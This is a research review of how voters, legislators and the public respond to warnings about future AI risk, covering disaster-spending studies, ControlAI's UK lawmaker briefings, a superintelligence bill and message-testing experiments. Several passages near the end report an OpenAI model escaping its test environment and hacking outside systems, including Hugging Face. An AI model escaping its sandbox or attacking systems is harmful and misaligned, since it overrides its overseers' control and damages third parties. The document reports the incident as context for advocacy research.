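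When one outcome can't settle the matter, a forecaster's record on smaller questions is a better guide. Rode advises people who want their big predictions believed to show first that they can make little ones. The AI Futures Project did something like this in February 2026, when it published grades for *AI 2027*'s predictions about 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also said that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed, although the blog's author worked on *AI 2027* and is hardly neutral.

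Researchers do not seem to have measured whether people lose trust in AI warnings when a predicted date passes. Menon and Zhang's experiment comes closest, but none of its dates had passed when people answered. The earthquake advisory suggests most people would tolerate another warning but do less in response. AI could be different. Companies that oppose regulation have a reason to remind people of a missed date, but incidents involving real AI systems may make the next warning more believable. Researchers could survey the same people about their trust in AI forecasters now and in January 2028, when the year in the best-known title will be over.

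## How voters and legislators respond to risks that lie ahead

Legislators make rules in response to warnings, and most of them also want to keep their seats. If they spend money now on a danger that may arrive in ten years, voters will reward them only if those voters notice the spending and think it worthwhile. American election results suggest that voters don't reward such spending, at least when the danger is a natural disaster, but surveys suggest that many would if they heard about it.

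### Votes for relief, but not for preparation

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They looked at how the vote in each county changed as spending there changed, after allowing for national swings.

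The president's party did better where relief spending rose, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. In *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, Malhotra (2012) estimates that doubling relief before an election gains the party about half a percentage point, which could decide a very close race.

Voters were ignoring a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they added the savings in later terms, the total came to about $15. (These are averages for the projects that governments chose to fund, so the next project on the list might save less.)

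Impatience alone doesn't explain why voters ignored the spending. Even if the full $7.37 saved by each dollar arrived ten years later, it would be worth about $2.11 to voters under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.25. Voters who discounted that steeply should still have wanted the government to spend the dollar, if they knew what it would save.

Politicians seem to have responded to these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief spending, but not significantly more preparedness spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew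 had focused on failures to help the victims.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons besides shortsightedness why voters might reward only relief. Relief mostly goes to individuals as payments, while a flood wall protects everyone behind it. Relief also makes the news. The flood that tests the wall may come years after the president who paid for it has left office, and nobody can see how bad the flood would have been without the wall. A government that prevented an AI catastrophe would find it especially hard to show what its rules had achieved, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether or not the rules were necessary.

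In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Participants also rated imaginary governors running for reelection. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

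People may want to sound prudent in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendum results. They found 11 measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters that state legislatures put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such measures on all subjects. However, some of the votes followed a recent disaster, so people may have voted to prepare for the next one because of harm that had already happened.

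These findings fit the election results if voters rarely hear about preparedness spending. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, and voters in a referendum learn what they would be paying for. A voter in an ordinary presidential election may not know that the government has strengthened a local dam. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If Gilens and colleagues are right, campaigners who want governments to prepare for AI risks should publicly praise politicians who do so, because voters may not find out otherwise.

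### Doubting that the benefit will come

Gilens and colleagues asked about prevention without saying when the disaster would strike. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested experimentally whether the timing of a policy's benefits changes support for it. According to the political science site Good Authority, participants considered a reform that would impose immediate costs to prevent a crisis in a public program. Support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was 40 years away.

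Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that participants discounted distant benefits out of impatience. Participants mostly doubted that the benefits would ever arrive, because they were unsure whether the policy would work over such a long period and whether later politicians would stick to it.

In the discounting formula, this kind of doubt lowers p, the probability of the outcome. If a government has a 3 percent chance of abandoning the reform in any year, the reform has an 86 percent chance of surviving five years and a 30 percent chance of surviving 40. Even a perfectly patient voter would then value a benefit due in 40 years about a third as much as the same benefit due in five.

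Such doubts are reasonable, as the British government showed when it stopped paying for the Fleming Fund.

A campaigner who thinks voters are impatient will try to make the harm seem closer. If voters mostly doubt that the benefit will arrive, making the policy harder to abandon might work better. A retraining fund that employers already pay into, for example, is easier to believe in than a promise to create one in 2035. Jacobs and Matthews' experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because it concerned a different kind of policy.

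### Politicians' own judgment

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compares the choices that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel made in decision tasks with those of people who were not politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment, and sometimes more so. Campaigners therefore have little reason to assume that a legislator will weigh a distant harm more carefully than a voter would, even though thinking about policy is a legislator's job. A legislator may also misjudge what voters want, as in the research on disaster relief.

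Legislators' views on AI have changed quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

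No AI disaster happened between the two surveys. The most obvious change was that anybody could now try the technology, so a visible new ability may persuade politicians in a similar way to a visible harm. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences over that year, and they surveyed town and county officials, who don't write national AI law. Across both surveys, 52 percent of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that many would have found a briefing useful.

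In early 2026 the communications consultancy Teneo asked 102 British members of Parliament (MPs) which of six arguments against greater use of AI would be most persuasive to MPs. Its report, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), gives these results:

| Argument against AI | MPs who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI already makes fraud, abuse and hostile attacks easier | 31% |
| AI may eventually do large-scale or irreversible harm that nobody can predict | 29% |
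| Many middle-income jobs will disappear | 17% |
| Artists and writers will be unable to make a living | 10% |
| AI uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% |
| AI enables mass surveillance and reproduces bias | 5% |

The first argument describes a present harm and the second a future one, and the number of MPs who chose each differed by about two. The argument about future job losses was much less popular than either, so an argument's subject seems to have mattered more than the timing of the harm. But this was a forced-choice test, and an unusual one, because MPs were guessing what would persuade other MPs.

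Teneo also asked MPs to choose among six benefits of AI to society, and 64 percent picked faster diagnosis and new treatments in the National Health Service. Anyone who asks an MP to restrict AI because of a future catastrophe is therefore competing with a benefit that constituents might notice before the next election.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test what gets legislators' attention. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy, randomly choosing which version each office received (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*).

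Some offices got an email with a story, others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Each email also emphasized either economic and international competition or social and ethical effects, which made six versions. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

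The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators. Compared with the control email, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, and the two did not clearly differ. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information.

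Schiff and Schiff say the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had not yet legislated on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions.

This email experiment is good evidence about attention, the first step of policy uptake, because the emails were real and the offices didn't know they were choosing between messages. But the clicks may have come from curious staffers, and the control email said little about AI, so part of the gain may come from having something to read.

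The experiment did not vary when the harm happened. Williams's arrest was in the past, while competition with China was still developing, but the stories differ in so many other ways that comparing them would show almost nothing about the effect of timing.

Researchers at Penn State later ran five similar trials with American legislators who had shown an interest in substance use. Legislators were more likely to click on a fact sheet when the sender told a story about their own experience of substance use or their own reasons for studying it. Stories about somebody else didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement. The researchers suggest that such stories can seem inauthentic. These findings conflict with the Schiffs' result, since their think tank was not telling its own story about Williams, but the subject and the recipients were different.

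If the Penn State result applies to AI, a graduate who can't find a first job should write the email about entry-level work. Nobody can write as a survivor of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the nearest equivalent may be an engineer who explains why she left an AI company over its safety practices.

Legislators also want to know how many people agree with the sender. *Information, politicization, and reputation*, by Stevens and Willems, studied 158 interest groups across 65 European Union policy issues. Groups that emphasized their supporters' backing had more influence on the European Commission's agenda than groups that emphasized expert information. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, by Daniel Schiff, found that public discussion of AI tended to come before U.S. federal policymakers' attention to it, but the way the public talked about AI seemed to influence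 policymakers only when people discussed its economic effects. A public argument about jobs may therefore be more likely to reach them than one about ethics, although policymakers and the public could both be reacting to the same news.

### ControlAI's briefings

The largest record of politicians hearing about catastrophic AI risk comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42 percent of the briefings were for MPs, 35 percent for members of the House of Lords, and 22 percent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

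ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a short statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialized AI for science and medicine, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

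When ControlAI first showed the statement in Parliament, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed it. The staffers and MPs evidently misjudged what their colleagues would accept, much as the forecasters in the 63-country climate experiment misjudged what would change behavior.

The first few signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing García Martínez to colleagues, and lawmakers found it easier to join people they already trusted.

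García Martínez (2025) explained her approach in an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She showed lawmakers the list of people who had signed a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, instead of asserting the risk herself. One lawmaker remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." García Martínez then explained that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and brought polls and press articles to show that the public was interested.

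Between 80 and 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their experience of it did not always help. One staffer said that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Someone meeting the parliamentarian could respond by asking whether boards always prevent harm, which isn't possible with a leaflet.

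García Martínez credits present harms as well as the extinction message. She says harms such as deepfakes had become hard to ignore, especially after new tools let people make and spread sexualized images on a large scale, and that this led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. She also thinks rapid progress made the issue feel immediate. Hearing from constituents about fake nude images might well have made lawmakers more willing to believe that the same industry could do something worse.

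A parliamentarian interrupted one of García Martínez's briefings to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Legislators could leave well aware of the risk and still not know how to act on it. After that, she began mentioning practical steps earlier in her briefings. This fits Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's climate experiment, in which practical information worked better than presenting the risk as closer in time.

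### What the signatures are worth

ControlAI had no comparison group of lawmakers who were asked to sign a similar statement after a briefing that began with fraud or job losses, so nobody can say whether the talk of extinction helped, hurt or made no difference. García Martínez also works for ControlAI, whose success she describes.

A second assessment, a 2026 post co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, is only partly independent. The post discloses that ControlAI staff founded the group and belong to it. It counts 125 supporters of the campaign by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, and reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting.

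García Martínez reported a success rate of one in three in a 2025 post. If the two figures count the same thing, more than half of the later meetings must have succeeded. ControlAI asked for a statement about extinction throughout, so something other than the request must explain the improvement, perhaps a better presentation, earlier signatures or news about AI.

The 2026 assessment compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain, including these three:

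| Campaign | What it asked politicians to do | Support | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign the statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

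ControlAI gathered names quickly for a group that had about three people briefing British politicians and no contacts when it began. But comparing its speed with that of other campaigns can't isolate the effect of warning about a future catastrophe, because the campaigns differed in their subjects, requests and methods.

The Big Ask is the most encouraging case for people who warn about future harm. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and in 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, the first binding national climate law. Politicians can evidently legislate against a largely future risk when enough voters ask them to. ControlAI has had less help from voters. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to only five to ten signatures, according to the assessment.

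Lawmakers give up little by signing ControlAI's statement. Signing doesn't commit them to vote for a particular law. The statement's first sentence reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker can accept it without believing that extinction is likely. The last sentence is a request for the government to keep an existing promise. García Martínez points out that the early supporters felt they were taking a risk, which is plausible, but that risk must have shrunk once dozens of colleagues had signed.

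Supporters don't all have the same reasons either. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament. She spoke of an existential threat, but also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development and said that success would include serious investment in British AI. She also cited an attack that had already happened, a cyberattack in July 2026 by an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test, and was astonished that the news gave it so little prominence.

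The Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two houses. Members of the House of Lords never face an election, so the incentives that Healy and Malhotra describe don't apply to them. The roughly 46 supporters in the House of Commons make up about 7 percent of MPs.

ControlAI could learn more by randomly varying its own message, but testing this through briefings alone would be slow. If it had opened half of the 140 briefings with extinction and half with deepfakes, and about half of all the lawmakers had signed, one opening would have had to beat the other by about 24 percentage points for ControlAI to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Varying its emailed meeting requests would work better because it sends far more of them. It could then record who agrees to meet and who later signs.

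### From a statement to a bill

Some supporters have done more than sign. Members of the House of Lords have held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but by early May the Commons had not yet considered it.

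Sobel then introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict work that might lead to such systems and require that work to be monitored. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide agreement.

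Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The bill is therefore better evidence that the risk has reached the legislative agenda than that Parliament is about to act on it.

In his speech, Sobel supported a warning about a future danger with a claim about what people know today. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but he told MPs that no company, government or individual knows how to keep it under human control. A listener can find this worrying without accepting any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Sobel also called superintelligence a potential "rogue power" inside Britain's data centers, which presents an unfamiliar technical problem as a familiar one of national security.

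The amendment may be easier to pass than the bill. It would impose most of its burdens only if a minister used the power, while a ban would restrict companies immediately. Even someone who thinks an emergency is unlikely can agree that the government should be able to respond to one.

Companies that want fewer rules have much better access to the people who control the parliamentary timetable. A hundred sympathetic backbenchers can question ministers but can't make them find time for a bill. The 2026 assessment counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Not all of the meetings with the industry and its supporters involved lobbying against regulation.

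### Why a message might work only in a meeting

An extinction warning could have little effect on average public support for regulation and still win over some lawmakers. Experiments on the public usually report an average, which can hide opposite reactions. Suppose a warning makes 30 of 100 people more supportive of regulation by 7 points and the other 70 less supportive by 3 points. The average change is zero. If 100 lawmakers reacted the same way, a campaigner could gain up to 30 allies, and only one would need to introduce a bill.

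In a mass campaign, the people whom a message annoys may vote against the policy or share their irritation online. A lawmaker who finds a briefing far-fetched will more often thank the visitors and do nothing. (García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite even when unconvinced, so she judges meetings by what they do afterward.)

A briefing also gives people time to deal with their doubts. García Martínez's briefings lasted about 45 minutes, while participants in most message experiments read a few paragraphs. If people mainly discount future benefits because they don't believe in them, as Jacobs and Matthews found, then a chance to ask questions should matter more for distant harms than for familiar ones such as fraud, which people already believe are real.

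Lawmakers can act on a warning in ways that most people can't. A member of the public who is alarmed about superintelligence can sign a petition or write a letter, but may reasonably doubt that it will help. An MP can question a minister the same week. A warning is more useful to someone who has a next step, and an MP who asks what to do can be given one suited to the job.

These advantages shrink as a proposal gets closer to becoming law. A bill needs a majority, so its supporters must win over lawmakers who never accepted a briefing and ministers who hear from the industry far more often. They will want to know what the rule would cost, who would pay and whether their voters care.

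## Experiments with messages about AI risk

ControlAI's briefings warn lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction. Some critics think such warnings do damage even when they succeed, because people who worry about a future catastrophe will care less about present harms such as biased software and faked images. Other campaigners complain that most of the public doesn't respond to talk of extinction. Researchers have tested both claims, and the evidence is mostly against the first. The second has more support, but the tests can't show whether the timing of the harm is the reason.

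### Whether one worry pushes out another

Crowding out happens when attention to one risk reduces attention to another. The best-known version is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so concern about one threat falls when concern about another rises. The psychologist Elke Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment comes and goes. The idea seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

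COVID-19 was a much harder test because it was a frightening and immediate threat that reached almost everybody at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four questions, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

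Public discussion changed far more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that in the United States, links about climate change fell from 0.25 percent to 0.05 percent of everything people shared on Facebook as the virus spread. Sharing of these links rose again during that autumn's wildfires.

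Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention to threats may well be finite, but that the evidence for a limit on worry is weak.

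In contrast, a British panel study by Beiser-Mcgrath, *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, found that people gave climate change and the environment a lower priority in June 2020, after the outbreak, than in November 2019. The size of the change depended partly on what had happened to their jobs and how much they worried about the cost of living. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the others, because someone who has just lost a job may put the economy first and still think climate change is as serious as ever. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, which seems fair.

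For a campaigner, the loss of attention may matter more than the fact that people remain worried, because policy uptake begins with attention. A risk can drop out of the news even when polls show that the public is as concerned as ever.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Two risks from AI might compete for attention less than a virus and a warming climate do, because they come from the same technology and often the same companies. Somebody who becomes afraid of one may start to distrust the whole industry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

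Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

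The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so the last column shows whether each result remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.28 | Yes |
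| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
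| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. The only result that suggests crowding out is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. A simple average of the estimates from those two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The first experiment hints at the opposite of crowding out, since reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of everyday harm.

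In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps people rate anything serious highly, in which case impact ratings are a poor way to compare extinction with a harm like a biased hiring program.

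A larger problem with using these experiments to dismiss crowding out is that Hoes and Gilardi mainly measured something close to worry, and in the pandemic people's attention shifted while their worry did not. Asking about biased software in a survey also reminds people that it exists. To find out whether extinction stories take attention from other harms, researchers would have to record which articles people choose to open, or which dangers they mention without a prompt. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

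### Who gains from talk of extinction

Many critics care less about survey respondents than about editors, investors and governments. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords made a similar point. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. (It didn't rule out a catastrophe.)

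Some critics go further and argue that extinction talk serves the AI industry. They say it makes AI products seem very powerful, which appeals to investors, and that rules written for a future superintelligence would not cover today's chatbots and hiring software.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this argument by considering whether extinction talk causes each effect that critics allege, and whether that effect would distract anyone from present harms. Investment has a simpler explanation. ChatGPT attracted the money, the money sped up development, and faster development made people more afraid of extinction. Investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, since companies have reasons to worry about harms that could damage their brands.

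These are good objections to a claim about cause, but they don't settle how governments spend their time. A committee that can hold ten hearings a year and gives three to superintelligence has seven left for everything else, unless interest in superintelligence leads Parliament to hold more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this by counting hearings and research grants on each kind of harm before and after 2023, when extinction warnings became prominent.

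### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings don't mobilize people. They give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic.

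They cite internet searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after leading scientists and executives signed the 2023 warning. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots, including that of a boy named Adam Raine.

Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, because it is deadly and unfamiliar to most people, yet it has drawn mass protests. Trippenbach and colleagues address this case, saying that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could frighten its audience because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, a future catastrophe can move people when it resembles something that has already happened.

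Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to compare six themes. They wrote three messages for each theme, 18 in all. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A message scores zero if people choose it as most and least compelling equally often. Every message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking probably reflects what these participants preferred at the time.

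Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their lives. Their ranking of themes only loosely supports this. An AI-designed weapon of mass destruction ranked above inequality and mental health, even though those two are part of most people's lives and such a weapon is not. They also report that existential risk came last in all demographic groups, but their detailed results place it fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

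The wording of a single message could also determine whether a theme scored well. One of the mental health messages was a story about an AI therapist that seemed good until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it brought the theme's average down from zero to below zero. With three messages per theme, we can't be sure that extinction would still have ranked last if its messages had been better written.

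Since this was a forced-choice test, it shows which messages people believe would move them, and people are often wrong about that. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the researcher Ganga Shreedhar says that people asked for gentle, polite climate messages. But when she and her colleagues tried messages on 350,000 people, the ones that did best were urgent messages and those that mentioned floods near people's homes and told them what to do.

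In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of losing one to AI as a political matter. They often felt that it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner's message about jobs can therefore be the most compelling of 18 and still prompt readers to look for a course without getting them to write to Congress.

The people behind this test are openly campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to be more concerned about AI, and their coauthors work at the agency Blue State and at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They describe themselves as people who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to do worse. They hope that people who mobilize over jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

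### What people in five countries worry about

Seismic had also polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52 percent worried about their children befriending an AI, and 69 percent about their children starting a romantic relationship with one.

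AI ranked low on the list of problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This suggests another reason why messages about jobs did well in the American test. Unemployment was a political issue long before ChatGPT, so campaigners who mention job losses are appealing to a concern people already have. Messages about extinction by AI have no similar older issue to draw on, except perhaps nuclear war.

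The poll also shows that a national average describes few people. Seismic sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. One group, which it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI heavily and trusts it with tasks such as managing money, but is also very worried about its risks and protests more than most people. Seismic estimates that there are 20.2 million of them in the five countries. A campaign that needs a few thousand determined volunteers might do better to find out what motivates this group than to use the message with the best average score.

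### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomized trial in 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

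The strongest harm scores exactly 100, so the index probably scores the harms relative to one another. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers acted, and such a scale can make small differences look large. If, for example, 23 percent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 30 percent after reading about the strongest harm and 24 percent after reading about extinction, then a scale that sets 23 percent to 0 and 30 percent to 100 gives extinction a score of 14, although it is only six percentage points behind the strongest harm.

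By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is stronger evidence of support than a stated intention, though signing in an online survey takes seconds. The figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show that any one message worked. Social Change Lab's original plan, published on the crowdfunding site Manifund, had eight groups. If the final trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, and the researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in signing rates between two groups only if it was at least about 8 percentage points.

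Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were more willing to act on harms they saw as happening now, and on harms to others they were concerned about.

The finding about timing is the British trial's closest support for warnings about present harms, but the researchers assigned people to different harms, not different dates. Environmental harm from AI is already happening, unlike extinction, but that is not the only difference between them. A data center also has an owner to be angry with, an address and usually a planning committee that can reject it. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) lists data centers that met with refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh within a couple of months. Because the trial compared only a handful of harms, any difference between data centers and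 extinction will appear to predict action, and timing is only one of many such differences.

According to the same network's summary of Social Change Lab's research, AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was therefore the most likely to prompt protest. Perhaps both accounts are right, and the harm that worries people most is not the one they are most willing to act on. If so, the summary's inference from concern to protest is a mistake that campaigners should avoid.

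Rankings of the same harms also vary a good deal with the audience and the question.

| Harm | American adults (Trippenbach and colleagues) | British adults (Social Change Lab) | British MPs (Teneo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage or energy use | Not among the six themes | 100 out of 100 | Chosen by 8% |
| Job loss | First of six themes | 58 out of 100 | Chosen by 17% |
| Extinction or other large, irreversible harm | Last of six themes | 14 out of 100 | Chosen by 29% |

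The MPs, who were guessing about their colleagues, ranked the three harms in the reverse of the British public's order. The Americans could not choose the environment, so "jobs and children" may be the best answer only among the options Trippenbach and colleagues offered.

Social Change Lab is not neutral. Its stated aim was to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Randomization and a preregistered plan limit how far its sympathies could shape the results, but it still chose the harms and worded the texts.

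### An incident that made the future believable

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show how they felt as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what changed between the two rounds.

The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According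 to Engagious, warnings of future dangers that had looked like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

Engagious calls the effect sizable, but a focus group can't measure it. Different people took part in each round, the groups were small, and the script had changed in other ways. For example, the second version included an admission that the dangers sounded like Hollywood, and it left out a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI had not believed about themselves. Engagious was also looking for a story that would win support for safety rules, and it calls the industry-friendly script it tested the "opposition".

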